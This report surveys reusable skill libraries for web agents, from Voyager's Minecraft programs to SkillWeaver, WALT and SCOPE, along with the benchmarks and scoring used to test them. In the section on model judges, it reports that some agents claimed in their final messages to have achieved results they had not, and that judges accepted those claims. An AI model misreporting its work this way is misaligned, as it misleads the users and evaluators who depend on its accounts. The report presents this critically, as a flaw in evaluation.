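# Reusable code skill libraries for web agents, and their translation into written procedures

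## Web agents, stored skills and how they are tested

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks in a browser by repeatedly observing a page and choosing an action. A user might ask one to find the cheapest coffee mug in a shop, post a question on a forum or change a delivery address. Tasks like these share many routines, such as searching, sorting and filling in forms. Since 2023, researchers have built agents that save a routine after it has worked and reuse it later. A saved routine is called a skill, and an agent's collection of skills is its skill library.

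Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent, stored its skills as small programs, and SkillWeaver applied the idea to websites in 2025. Other systems store skills as plain-language instructions, or in both forms, partly because a program may fail when the page it was written for changes.

### The observe-and-act loop

At each step, the agent receives an observation of the current page and returns one action, which the browser performs. This repeats until the agent reports an answer, declares the task finished or runs out of steps. The language model that chooses the actions is called the backbone model. The agent framework is the software around it, which determines what input the model receives, which actions it can take and how many steps it gets. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt.

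*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides a set of test websites that much of the work on web skills still uses. An agent can see a page as a screenshot, as the document object model (DOM), which is the tree of elements that the browser builds from the page's code, or as the accessibility tree, a structured text description used by assistive software such as screen readers. The accessibility tree leaves out DOM elements that do not matter for displaying the page's contents, and gives each remaining element's role (such as link or button), its text, and properties such as whether it can take keyboard focus. Many web agents read the accessibility tree, often with a screenshot, because it is much shorter than the DOM and keeps most of the structure.

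The agent acts through primitive actions, which are single browser operations such as clicking, typing or scrolling. The agent in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) starts with fifteen, which also include opening and closing tabs, going to an address and sending the user a message. Frameworks commonly number the elements on a page so that the model can specify which one to click. If the "Add to Cart" button is number 1582, the model clicks it by giving that number.

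These numbers change from task to task. Wang and colleagues reproduce notes that an agent saved from three tasks on one shopping site, in which the search field is number 621, then 565, then 473. A program meant for later use needs a more stable way to find elements, usually a selector, which is an expression that locates an element on a page. A selector can refer to the DOM ("the element of class submission__inner") or to a role and label ("the button labelled Search"). *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the choices several systems made. SkillWeaver's programs find elements by role. WALT, a 2025 system that turns a site's own functions into callable programs, combines a DOM selector with two further identifiers. Both approaches rely on features that the site's owner can change without notice. Interface drift is change over time in a website's layout, labels, page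 structure or page flow.

### Why an agent without memory repeats itself

Suppose a web agent has to find Bluetooth headphones in an online shop. It clicks the search box, types the query and presses Enter, reading the page before each action. These three actions take three calls to the backbone model, each of which includes the page's text and could produce a wrong action. If the next task is to find a coffee mug on the same site, the first three actions are the same except for the query, but the model has no record of the earlier run and has to work them out again.

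In *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still treats the next one as new. In *WebXSkill*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that working out a solution afresh each time is not only wasteful but also creates another opportunity for planning and execution errors. The first WebArena results gave some early evidence of this unreliability. Zhou and colleagues wrote their tasks from templates, so that several tasks differ only in a name or a number. Of the 61 templates they examined, GPT-4 solved every variation of just four. Part of this inconsistency comes from the tasks themselves, because filling in a template can change the difficulty. Copying one named code repository is easy, for example, while copying every repository that a company owns requires repeating the same steps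 many times.

### Two places to keep a skill

Wang and colleagues describe an agent with two stores that can grow. The memory *M* is text that the backbone model reads. The set *A* holds the actions it can call, and at the start *A* contains only primitive actions. At each step the model picks an action from *A*, given *M* and everything it has observed and done so far in the task. When the agent extracts a new skill *d* from a successful run, there are two places to put it:

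- a written procedure joins the memory, so that *M* becomes *M* ∪ {*d*};
- a code skill joins the actions, so that *A* becomes *A* ∪ {*d*}.

Neither change alters the backbone model's weights. Both stores reach the model as part of its input, so even a code skill adds some text to that input, because the function and the arguments it takes must be listed there.

In the product search example, the left column shows a function that Wang and colleagues' agent wrote for its own use, and the right column describes the same routine in words.

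| Code skill | Written procedure |
|---|---|
| `def search_product(search_box_id, query):` | To search the shop for a product: |
| `click(search_box_id)` | 1. Click the search box. |
| `fill(search_box_id, query)` | 2. Type the product's name. |
| `keyboard_press('Enter')` | 3. Press Enter. |

With the function in *A*, the model makes one call and the framework runs all three lines. With the written steps in *M*, the model chooses three actions, one at a time, and looks at the page between them. If a cookie notice covers the search box, the function may fail halfway, whereas a model following the steps can see the notice, close it and carry on. Following the steps takes two more model calls, however, and the model can still click the wrong thing. *WebXSkill* (Wang and colleagues) uses the term "grounding gap" for the problem that text can guide the agent but can't be executed, while executable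 code usually gives the agent nothing to reason with when it breaks.

Code skills also differ in how much page-specific detail they hard-code. `search_product` requires the model to look up the search box's current number and pass it in. Another function from the same agent, `open_marketing_reviews`, takes no arguments and clicks two links by their fixed names, so it fails on any site without those links.

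### Skills, tools and APIs

Papers in this literature use "skill" and "tool" inconsistently. Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish "programmatic" from "textual" skills, while Lou and colleagues call the program a "tool" and only the text a "skill". For Jiang and colleagues, a tool is a single fixed operation and a skill is something longer that may call tools, which nearly reverses Lou and colleagues' usage. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a test of how skills survive changes to a site, describes SkillWeaver's products as API functions and WALT's as tools, though both are stored programs that operate a website. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, finds at least six structurally different things called "skills", including add-on model weights and records of past cases.

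"API" is the most confusing term because it already has an established meaning, an interface that a site's developers provide so that other software can reach its data directly. Hybrid-Agent, one of the systems that Lou and colleagues test, works with more than 2,000 such interfaces, all written by people. These interfaces do not depend on buttons or page layout, so we can infer little from their success about programs that an agent pieced together from its own clicks.

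In this report, a code skill is a stored program that carries out a routine when called. A written procedure is a stored routine in natural language that the agent reads and follows with its own actions. "Skill" on its own can mean either.

### The benchmarks

WebArena has 812 tasks from 241 templates. The sites are working copies of familiar kinds of website: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, a GitLab server for software projects and a map. Researchers host them on their own machines and can reset them to the same starting state, so interface drift occurs only if someone introduces it on purpose. In 2023 the best GPT-4 agent had a success rate (the share of test tasks completed) of 14.41%, compared with 78.24% for computer science students on a sample of 170 tasks. *VisualWebArena* (2024) extends the approach to 910 tasks that require looking at images, on a classified-ads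 site, a shop and a forum.

*WebVoyager* (2024) tests agents on 15 popular live websites. By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates near 90% on it. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) doubted that agents had become that good, and tested an agent that only wrote a Google query and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. Their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and the same search agent solved 22% of a sample of them. OpenAI's Operator, the best of the six agents they tested on Online-Mind2Web, completed 61%.

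Benchmarks that use live websites become outdated as the sites change. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from an older collection and found that 47% had either become impossible or had an outdated reference route. In 2026, *WebXSkill* used only 11 of WebVoyager's 15 sites because site changes and bot checks had made the tasks on the other four invalid.

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) is a newer self-hosted benchmark with 300 tasks on 20 web applications. Two agents share the best score of 62.3%: Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running GPT 6.1 Sol. Some of the applications, such as two file-storage services, do similar jobs through different pages, so the benchmark is well suited to testing whether a routine that works on one application also works on another. Most of the published evidence on skill libraries still comes from the older benchmarks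 and from weaker models.

Scores from different papers are rarely comparable, even when they use the same benchmark. Lou and colleagues leave out WebArena's multi-site tasks, the *WebXSkill* experiments use a cleaned subset of 154 tasks, and another common subset, WebArena-Lite, has 165. The agent framework affects scores at least as much as the choice of tasks. Lou and colleagues found that GPT-5 with no stored skills completed 52.9% of WebArena tasks in WALT's framework, 39.2% in SkillWeaver's and 36.5% in Hybrid-Agent's. Many of the gains that papers credit to skills are smaller than that 16.4-point range. A comparison is fair only if it tests the agent with and without the library while keeping the framework, backbone model and task list the same.

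### Scoring by program and by model

On a self-hosted site, a program can check the result. For a question, WebArena's scoring script compares the agent's answer with a reference answer by looking for an exact match or for required words. Where wording can vary, it uses a language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same. For a task that changes something, the script inspects the site itself. For example, if the task is to ask on the New York forum whether one needs a car there, the script checks that the newest post's URL belongs to that forum and that its text contains the required phrase. The score does not depend on the agent's route, which is important for testing skills because an agent with a good library ought to take a different route.

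Such scripts are strict, and some are wrong. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports a review of 229 WebArena tasks that three different agents had all failed. About 134 of them, a fifth of all the tasks under study, had faulty annotations or faulty scoring. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people re-examine the failed runs of GPT 5.5 in four settings. Success rates rose by 5.45 to 8.49 points, though reviewing only failures could only raise them. The errors also affected some settings more than others. According to the script, a limit of 25 steps gave a success rate 3.6 points lower than a limit of 15, but after human review the difference was 0.6 points. WebArena-Verified, a later release used in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), contains audited tasks and reference answers, and its scoring rules give the same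 result every time.

The audit also shows that a difference of a few points can mean little on a short task list. When Gan and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 written guidance drawn from earlier task procedures, its corrected success rate rose from 34.55% to 38.18%. With the guidance, 20 tasks went from failure to success and 14 from success to failure. A statistical test on the paired results gave *p* = 0.392, so chance could easily account for the difference.

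On live sites, nobody outside the company can query the database, and correct answers change from week to week. A second language model therefore usually judges whether the agent succeeded, based on the task and the agent's actions and screenshots. The *WebVoyager* team reported 85.3% agreement between their judge and human raters. Xue and colleagues measured only 74% to 79% for the same method on newer agents. They attribute this mostly to the agents' final messages, in which agents sometimes claimed results they had not achieved and the judge accepted those claims. Their own method, WebJudge, ignores the final message. It lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and then gives a verdict. It agrees with human raters about 85% of the time.

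That still leaves roughly one verdict in seven in dispute, and the choice of judge can change the size of a result. In the *WebXSkill* experiments on Online-Mind2Web, Wang and colleagues compared an agent that could call stored skills with one that had none but could take up to three actions per step. The agent with skills scored 8.3 points higher according to one judge, 9.7 according to another and 3.3 according to WebJudge. Since all three favoured the skills, it seems safer to conclude that they helped than to say by how much.

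### Percentage points and relative gains

Wang and colleagues report in their 2025 abstract that an agent with code skills beats the same agent without them "by 23.5%" in success rate on WebArena. This is a relative gain. The success rate rose from 32.7% to 40.4%, which is 7.7 percentage points, or about 63 more tasks out of 812, and 7.7 is 23.5% of 32.7. Their 11.3% advantage over an agent with written procedures is also relative, and corresponds to a difference of 4.1 points, between 36.3% and 40.4%. Both calculations are correct, but the same gain in points is a larger relative gain when the baseline is lower, which makes results look better in papers that start from a weak agent. With a 60% baseline, a gain of 7.7 points would be a relative gain of 12.8%.

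## Voyager's library of working programs

The skill libraries of web agents descend from Voyager, a Minecraft agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues presented in *VOYAGER* (2023). Minecraft is a video game with no set goal. Players explore a landscape that the game generates for each world, gather materials and make tools. The tools form a "tech tree", in which a wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamond.

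Voyager's main model was GPT-4. The version then available could not process images, so it received the game's state as text, including the character's position, inventory, and nearby blocks and creatures.

### From a proposed task to a stored program

Each cycle starts with what Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum, a prompt that asks GPT-4 for the next task. The prompt contains the current state, the tasks completed and failed so far, and the goal of discovering as many different things as possible. GPT-4 replies with one short task, such as mining three logs, which should be new but not too hard for the character's current equipment. The prompt also rules out tasks whose results do not show up in the text, such as placing torches or digging a hole of a certain size, so Voyager practised mostly on tasks that were easy to check.

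GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task. It is instructed to make the function "generic and reusable" and to have it check for the items it needs instead of assuming that the character has them. The framework runs the function in the game and collects feedback from three sources. The first is the game's messages about progress and obstacles, for example that the character needs two more planks to make a stick. The second is the code interpreter, which reports errors. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft, and after the error it changed the code to craft a wooden axe. The third is a critic, a separate GPT-4 prompt that receives the task and the character's state after the run. It decides whether the task succeeded and, if not, suggests what to do. In an example from the critic's prompt, the task is to craft a wooden pickaxe and the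 character has the planks and sticks but no pickaxe, so the correct response is to fail the attempt and give the recipe.

All of this feedback goes into the next prompt, and GPT-4 revises the function. If the critic reports success, Voyager stores the program. After four rounds without success, the curriculum lists the task as failed and proposes another, though it can return to the failed task later. The critic sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognise that string in the inventory meant the character had killed a spider.

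### How one program finds and calls another

The library is a vector database. When Voyager adds a program, GPT-3.5 describes it in at most six sentences. An embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Each entry's key is the embedding, and its value is the program.

For a new task, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to solve it. Voyager combines the suggestion with the latest feedback from the game, computes an embedding of the combined text, and retrieves the five programs whose keys are closest to that embedding. It repeats the search in every round because the feedback may show that the task requires something else. In a test on 309 samples, the closest match was correct 80.2% of the time, and the correct program was among the top five 96.5% of the time.

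The code of these five programs goes into GPT-4's prompt. Voyager has no menu of actions to which it could add a skill, because its only way of acting is to write a program and run it. GPT-4 reuses a stored function by calling it inside the new one. `catchFiveFishSafely`, one of the stored programs that Wang and colleagues print, works roughly like this:

```
catchFiveFishSafely:
    if the inventory has no fishing rod:
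        craftFishingRod          (another stored program)
        look for the rod again
    exploreUntil water is nearby (supplied function)
    walk to the water and equip the rod
    five times: fish             (supplied function)
```

The new program did not have to include the steps for making a fishing rod, and a later program that needs fish can call `catchFiveFishSafely`. Wang and colleagues expected the agent's abilities to grow quickly as new programs built on earlier ones.

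Errors can also go unnoticed when one program calls another, because a successful run tests only the branch that ran. `craftWoodenPlanks`, another of the printed examples, checks which kind of log the character is carrying and calls `mineWoodLog` if there is none. Unlike the fishing program, it doesn't check the inventory again afterwards, so it can't determine which kind of plank to make, and the next command fails. The program works only if the character already has a log, which was presumably the case when the critic approved it.

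### What the library contributed

Wang and colleagues measured speed in prompting iterations, in each of which GPT-4 writes or revises a program and the framework runs it. Voyager collected 63 different items in 160 iterations, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods according to the 2023 paper and 3.1 times as many according to the journal version, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). Voyager also made its first wooden tool 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT, a popular open-source program that splits a goal into subgoals and works through them.

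AutoGPT also lacked the curriculum and the critic, so these comparisons don't isolate the library's effect. Comparing Voyager with and without its library is a better test. The table gives the average number of rounds before the agent made its first tool of each kind, with the spread across runs. Each version had three runs of up to 160 rounds.

| First tool | With the library | Without the library |
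|---|---|---|
| Wood | 6 ± 2 | 7 ± 2 |
| Stone | 11 ± 2 | 9 ± 4 |
| Iron | 21 ± 7 | 29 ± 11 |
| Diamond | 102 (1 of 3 runs) | none in 3 runs |

For wood and stone, the library made almost no difference. AutoGPT needed 92 rounds on average for a wooden tool, so Voyager was about 13 times as fast even without the library. Most of the headline speed-up must therefore come from the other components. The library may have helped with iron, but the spreads of 7 and 11 rounds overlap. The diamond result is even weaker evidence, because only one of the six runs made a diamond tool, and if the library had no effect, that run would still have had an even chance of being one of the three with the library.

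Wang and colleagues also ran ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time and counting the items Voyager discovered, with consistent results. Without the library, Voyager kept up at first and then tended to level off, though the paper shows this only as a curve and gives no percentage. It makes sense that the library helps mainly in the later stages, because GPT-4 could easily write a short program for an early task from scratch, while later tasks depend on long chains of earlier ones. Choosing tasks at random instead of through the curriculum reduced the number of items by 93%, and removing the critic reduced it by 73%. With GPT-4 writing the code, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5.

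The clearest evidence for the library comes from four new tasks in a new world. Wang and colleagues emptied the character's inventory, had GPT-4 divide each task into subgoals, and allowed up to 50 rounds. Each entry gives the average number of rounds and how many of the three attempts succeeded.

| Task | Voyager with library | Voyager without library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
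| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | none |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |

Voyager was 22% to 47% faster with the library on all four tasks. It succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it, so the library mostly reduced the number of rounds needed and rarely affected whether the agent could do the task. Without the library, Voyager made no diamond tool in three exploration runs of 160 rounds each, yet it made a diamond pickaxe in two of three attempts when that was the assigned goal and it had only 50 rounds. The failures during exploration may therefore have been due as much to the tasks the curriculum proposed as to the limits of what GPT-4 could program.

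AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library, which was early evidence that one agent can use a library built by another. Both agents ran on GPT-4, however, so the test covered transfer to a new agent framework but not to a new backbone model. With three attempts per task, a difference of one success is hardly informative, and the consistent direction of the results across the four tasks is more persuasive than any single number in the table.

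A weaker model may depend on a library much more. *Odyssey* (2024) is a later Minecraft agent whose developers supplied the library. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) count 40 basic and 183 composite JavaScript skills in that library, some taken from Voyager. Without these skills, a model with 8 billion parameters was largely unable to write code that ran.

### A library that only grows

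Voyager had no procedure for tidying its library. According to a note on the released code, also titled *Voyager*, a new program can replace an old one of the same name, but there is no other way to retire a skill. Li therefore lists Voyager among the "expansion-only" systems in the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills*.

*Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted Voyager's method to Crafter, a simpler survival game inspired by Minecraft, with GPT-5.4-mini as the backbone model. After 200 training games, the libraries from three runs contained 1,077 functions on average. Many were near-duplicates, including 212 versions of a routine for collecting one log. The functions also built on one another only to a limited extent, although Wang and colleagues had hoped for this in Voyager. The paper's figures work out to roughly one call to another stored function for every two functions.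 In SpeedRunner, the paper's own system, which edits and merges its functions, there were about three calls per function.

In one of the three runs, the agent unlocked 15.3% of Crafter's 22 achievements with its full library of 909 functions and 17.3% with no library. Showing it only the newest 50 to 800 functions did not clearly beat showing it none. This doesn't overturn the Minecraft results, because the conditions were harder. Huang and colleagues did not let the agent retry from the same state or keep its inventory after dying, and in this test they listed the full library in the prompt, whereas the original Voyager retrieved five programs. The results still suggest that storing every success can produce a large library of little use.

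### Why a new world did not break the programs

Voyager's programs controlled the character through Mineflayer, an existing JavaScript interface for Minecraft, and a small set of functions that Wang and colleagues built on it. The command `mineBlock(bot, "stone", 8)` finds up to eight blocks of stone within 32 blocks of the character, walks to them and mines them. In a new world the stone is in different places, but its name, the command and the crafting recipes are the same. The stored programs could remain unchanged because the supplied functions located things for them.

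Websites share no common set of commands. A search box may have a different label on each site, and the label can change over time even on the same site. Voyager's programs were more like calls to a developer's API than stored clicks, so their success in a new world is weak evidence that click-based programs will work on a new website. Wang and colleagues did not directly compare Voyager with agents that play Minecraft from screen images, explaining that Mineflayer gave Voyager a higher level of control.

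Minecraft also made checking and retrying easy. The critic could read an exact inventory, and a character that died came back with its possessions. On a real website, an agent that places the wrong order can't simply start again. Jiang and colleagues attribute Voyager's success to a constrained environment in which running the code provides a reliable check. They contrast it with SkillsBench, a benchmark on which skills that models wrote for themselves lowered scores by 1.3 points on average and helped in only one of five configurations. Even in Minecraft, GPT-4 made the final judgment, so the reliable part of the check was the information the critic received.

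Later systems kept Voyager's practice of storing a skill only after it passes a check and retrieving it for related tasks. Web agents, however, had to explore each site to learn what it could do. Some newer systems also revise or remove skills that stop being useful.

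## How web agents collect skills from a website

A web agent needs successful attempts to extract skills from, and systems get these attempts in different ways. SkillWeaver and WALT explore a site before any user sets a task. The agent in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* learns from its tasks as it works on them. Skills can also come from existing recordings. In *WebXSkill*, Wang and colleagues extracted skills from other agents' trajectories, and BrowserBC, the system in *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026), turns recordings of people using a browser into written procedures.

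### How SkillWeaver chooses what to practise

Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWeaver*, adapted Voyager's automatic curriculum to websites, with GPT-4o as the backbone model. To propose a skill, GPT-4o receives a screenshot of the page, its address and accessibility tree, and the list of skills it has already proposed. It then lists shortcuts that users of the site might want, rates each one's usefulness on a scale up to 5, and estimates how many clicks and text entries each would take by hand. It adds the two numbers and picks the shortcut with the highest total.

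Zheng and colleagues wanted short skills, but this rule favors longer ones. A three-action search with a rating of 5 gets 8 points, while a twelve-action routine with a rating of 2 gets 14. This may partly explain what Lou and colleagues later found when they sorted stored functions by complexity. SkillWeaver's libraries contained a much larger share of long, task-specific functions than WALT's or a set of human-made interfaces, and agents never called a large part of SkillWeaver's functions on any WebArena task.

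The practice tasks are of three kinds:

- A procedural task is a sequence of actions with a result, such as entering a pill's colour and markings and submitting the form.
- A navigational task is to reach a certain part of the site, such as the customer reviews in a shop's administration pages. It also teaches the agent what each page is for.
- An information-seeking task is to collect data from a page, such as every commit in a code repository, which would take many repeated clicks by hand.

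For procedural and navigational tasks, the agent practises in the browser. At each step, GPT-4o writes a few lines of Python using Playwright, a library for controlling browsers, and the framework runs the code. For information-seeking tasks, GPT-4o writes a program that reads the data directly from the page's code.

GPT-4o also acts as the judge. It receives the task, the log of actions and a screenshot of the final page, and decides whether the attempt succeeded. Xue and colleagues found that model judges of this kind sometimes accept failed attempts on live-site benchmarks. Here, such an error can add a faulty function to the library.

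Each site got 160 iterations, each of which was either one attempt at a proposed skill or one test of an existing one. Later functions can call earlier ones, as in Voyager. On Cars.com, for example, `apply_multiple_filters` calls separate functions to close pop-ups, to select the make and model, and to set the distance and postcode. Lou and colleagues count more than 400 functions across the five WebArena sites, an average of 88 per site.

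### From a successful attempt to a stored function

On Drugs.com, a site about medicines, visitors can identify a pill from its colour, shape and imprint, which is the code stamped on it. SkillWeaver's function for this works roughly as follows:

```
identify_pill(page, imprint, color=None, shape=None):
    open the Pill Identifier page
    click the link "Agree and Continue"
    enter the imprint, and the colour and shape if given
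    click the Search button
```

GPT-4o wrote this function from the log of a successful attempt. The log covers only one pill, so GPT-4o had to replace that pill's details with arguments to make the function work for any pill. The docstring, a description at the top of a Python function, explains the arguments and contains a usage log. One entry records a successful run for a white, oval pill with the imprint 93 5510. Another records an error that occurred because several elements on the page matched the name "Search", and Playwright won't click when a selector is ambiguous.

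GPT-4o fixed this by selecting the button by the class names the site uses for styling. The new selector is unambiguous, but those names can change in any redesign. Zheng and colleagues generally steer the model towards selecting elements by role and label instead.

GPT-4o also receives rules for writing reusable functions. A function must begin by opening a fixed address, so that the agent can call it from any page. It should take a product's name as an argument rather than its internal number, which a user would not know. If a button is labelled "See reviews (194)", the selector should match any number in the brackets. The docstring must state what has to be true before the call. For example, `express_checkout`, a function for the WebArena shop, works only if the cart has something in it.

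A program then scans the function for common mistakes and, if it finds any, has GPT-4o write the function again. The last stage tests and debugs the function before the agent relies on it.

### SkillWeaver's original results

With the stored functions, GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena rose from 22.6% to 29.8%, or about 55 more of the 764 single-site tasks. The rate rose on all five sites, least on GitLab (4.4 points) and most on the forum (12.3 points). Zheng and colleagues also tested the agent on four live websites from Online-Mind2Web, choosing sites that had at least eight tasks and that Playwright could access. People checked the results.

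| Site | Tasks | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs.com | 23 | 65.0% | 87.0% |
| Flight booking | 17 | 11.7% | 29.4% |
| Cookpad (recipes) | 8 | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Cars.com | 9 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| All four | 57 | 40.2% | 56.2% |

The overall gain of 16 points amounts to nine tasks, five of them on Drugs.com. At least three of the Drugs.com tasks require exactly what `identify_pill` does. The agent did not see the test tasks while exploring, but the pill identifier is a prominent feature, and both GPT-4o and the people who wrote the tasks picked it. Exploration helps to the extent that the model picks features users want.

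On Cars.com, the functions took the agent to the right final page in four of the nine tasks. It then failed on the last steps, which required it to interpret the page.

The paper reports some relative gains inconsistently. For GPT-4o on WebArena, the results section gives 39.8%, which is actually the gain on the live sites. The table and the abstract give about 32%, which matches the rise in success rate from 22.6% to 29.8%. For GPT-4o-mini on WebArena, the text gives 54.3% and the table gives 45%, but the success rates in the table rise from 9.2% to 14.1%, a gain of 53%.

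WebArena's sites also have official interfaces for developers, so Zheng and colleagues compared their generated functions with these human-made ones. The two performed about equally well on the forum, which has few official interfaces, and on the shopping site, which has a moderate number. On GitLab and the map site, where the official interfaces cover much more, the human-made functions performed better.

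Lou and colleagues later found a wider gap between human-made interfaces and SkillWeaver's functions with newer models. Human-made interfaces raised the WebArena success rates of all five models they tested, by 12.4 to 19.6 points. SkillWeaver's functions gave mixed results, with GPT-5 scoring 37.4% with them and 39.2% without. When a site has a good official interface that the agent is allowed to use, there is little reason to rebuild the same functions from clicks.

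### WALT and the functions a site already offers

*WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that skills a model invents are often too specific or irrelevant. A website's designers have already built search boxes, filters, sorting menus and comment forms, so WALT's agent looks for these instead and turns each into a callable program.

The agent starts with an account on the site and visits the sections where users find, create or discuss things. It opens menus and hovers over drop-down lists to see what options exist. It then writes a list of functions, which may include only those it has seen working. Each entry has a verb-noun name, such as `create_listing`, a starting address, a goal and the page elements involved. Prabhu and colleagues ask for a minimal set of functions that the agent can combine.

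One agent then demonstrates each function in the browser, and a second turns the recording into a script. In a second pass, the scriptwriting agent tries to replace clicks with a change to the page's address. Many sites put search terms, filters and sort order in the address, so a script can open the results page directly. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the cheapest blue kayak on a classified-ads site. An agent clicking and typing through the site needs more than eight actions to search, choose the boats category and sort by price, while WALT's agent makes a single call, `search(query='blue kayak', category='Boats', sort_by='price')`. Address changes avoid the buttons and menus that interface drift affects, though they break if the site changes its address format. Some tasks, such as posting a comment or creating a listing, still require filling in a form.

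Prabhu and colleagues state the aim as minimising a sum for each program *u*:

FailRate(*u*) + StepCount(*u*) + AgenticRatio(*u*)

FailRate is the share of test inputs on which the program fails, StepCount is the number of browser operations it performs, and AgenticRatio is the share of its steps that need a language model while it runs. The published algorithm returns the first version that passes its tests and never calculates this sum, so the formula is best read as a list of preferences.

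Lou and colleagues count 8 programs per WebArena site in WALT's libraries, about a tenth of SkillWeaver's number. But WALT's smaller libraries cover fewer tasks. Agents called no stored program in 45% of tasks with WALT, compared with 21% with SkillWeaver and 11% with the human-made interfaces.

To test WALT's automatic discovery, Prabhu and colleagues also demonstrated a set of functions themselves. On VisualWebArena's classified-ads site, the agent completed 66.0% of tasks with programs made from these demonstrations, compared with 64.1% for the full WALT system. They conclude that automatic discovery recovers most of the benefit. However, the full system also had a better way of reading pages and a separate check of the final result. Without those two additions, GPT-5-mini completed 57.5% of the tasks with no stored programs, 61.5% with the discovered ones and 66.0% with the demonstrated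 ones. Discovery therefore added 4.0 points, a little under half of the 8.5 points added by demonstrations.

WALT scored 50.1% on WebArena overall. Prabhu and colleagues describe its results as the best or joint best on every site, but on the forum it scored 48.5%, while the agent from *Inducing Programmatic Skills* scored 54.7%. Their WebArena table also has no run of the same agent without stored programs. Lou and colleagues made that comparison with GPT-5 and got 52.9% without the programs and 50.9% with them, so WALT's high score seems to come from the backbone model and the framework. The evidence for the programs is better on VisualWebArena, where Prabhu and colleagues included that control and the success rate was up to 30.7% higher in relative terms with the programs.

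### SCOPE: from short skills to long tasks

An agent rarely completes a long, unfamiliar task in one attempt. If a task needs *L* correct decisions and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, the attempt succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. With *p* = 0.8 and *L* = 20, this is about 1.2%, or one success in 87 attempts on average, so a system that learns only from complete successes learns nothing from the other 86.

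Feng, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks*, propose a training method called SCOPE that keeps the useful parts of failed attempts. After a first attempt at a training task, it repeats three steps:

1. An auxiliary model, DeepSeek-V3.2, divides the latest trajectory into subtasks and decides which ones the agent achieved. It saves the achieved subtasks as skills and the others as failures.
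2. The skills connect page states, so together they form a map of places the agent can reach. DeepSeek-V3.2 picks a promising state from this map, with a preference for states the agent has seldom visited, and the framework replays the skills that lead there.
3. The system looks up earlier failures that began at that state and uses them to choose a better next action. In one variant DeepSeek-V3.2 chooses the action, and in the other the model in training chooses it after reading a summary of the failures. The agent then continues on its own.

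The paper illustrates this with a task about past orders in the WebArena shop. On its first attempt, the agent learned to open the order page and page through the list, but also ended up on a contact form by mistake. On the second and third attempts, it went straight to the orders but got stuck paging through them. On the fourth, it discovered that it could display more orders per page but still did not find the answer. On the fifth, SCOPE replayed the steps for opening the order page and changing the view, and the agent completed the task from there.

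If replay always works and DeepSeek-V3.2 always picks the right state, each further decision takes 1/*p* attempts on average. Twenty decisions at *p* = 0.8 then take about 25 attempts, compared with 87 when starting over each time. Feng and colleagues more cautiously assume that the number of states to choose from can grow with depth *k* as fast as *k*<sup>*α*</sup>, where *α* is the number of separate constraints in the task. They show that the standard deviation of the number of attempts then grows no faster than *L*<sup>(1+2*α*)/2</sup>/*p*, which is polynomial in the task length *L*. Starting over each time makes it grow exponentially. The proof assumes that the numbers of attempts needed at different depths are independent and that replaying a chain restores the same state.

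Unlike SkillWeaver and WALT, SCOPE keeps the whole trajectory of a successful attempt as training data. Fine-tuning on it makes the backbone model more likely to choose those actions. The training examples leave out the notes about earlier failures, so the model learns to act correctly without them. SCOPE has no skill library at test time so, unlike with a Python function, nobody can repair a skill after a site changes or give it to a different agent.

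The table compares SCOPE with the strongest other training method in each setting. WebRL generates new training tasks similar to the ones a model has failed. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains on ordinary attempts that succeed, and GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Benchmark | Model | Best other method | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | Llama3.1-8B | 45.8% (WebRL) | 54.3% |
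| WebArena-Lite | Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5% (RFT) | 41.6% |
| WebVoyager | Llama3.1-8B | 37.3% (RFT) | 42.8% |
| WebVoyager | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.1% (RFT) | 28.4% |
| WebShop | Llama3.1-8B | 76.2% (GRPO) | 85.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 80.8% (GRPO) | 84.6% |

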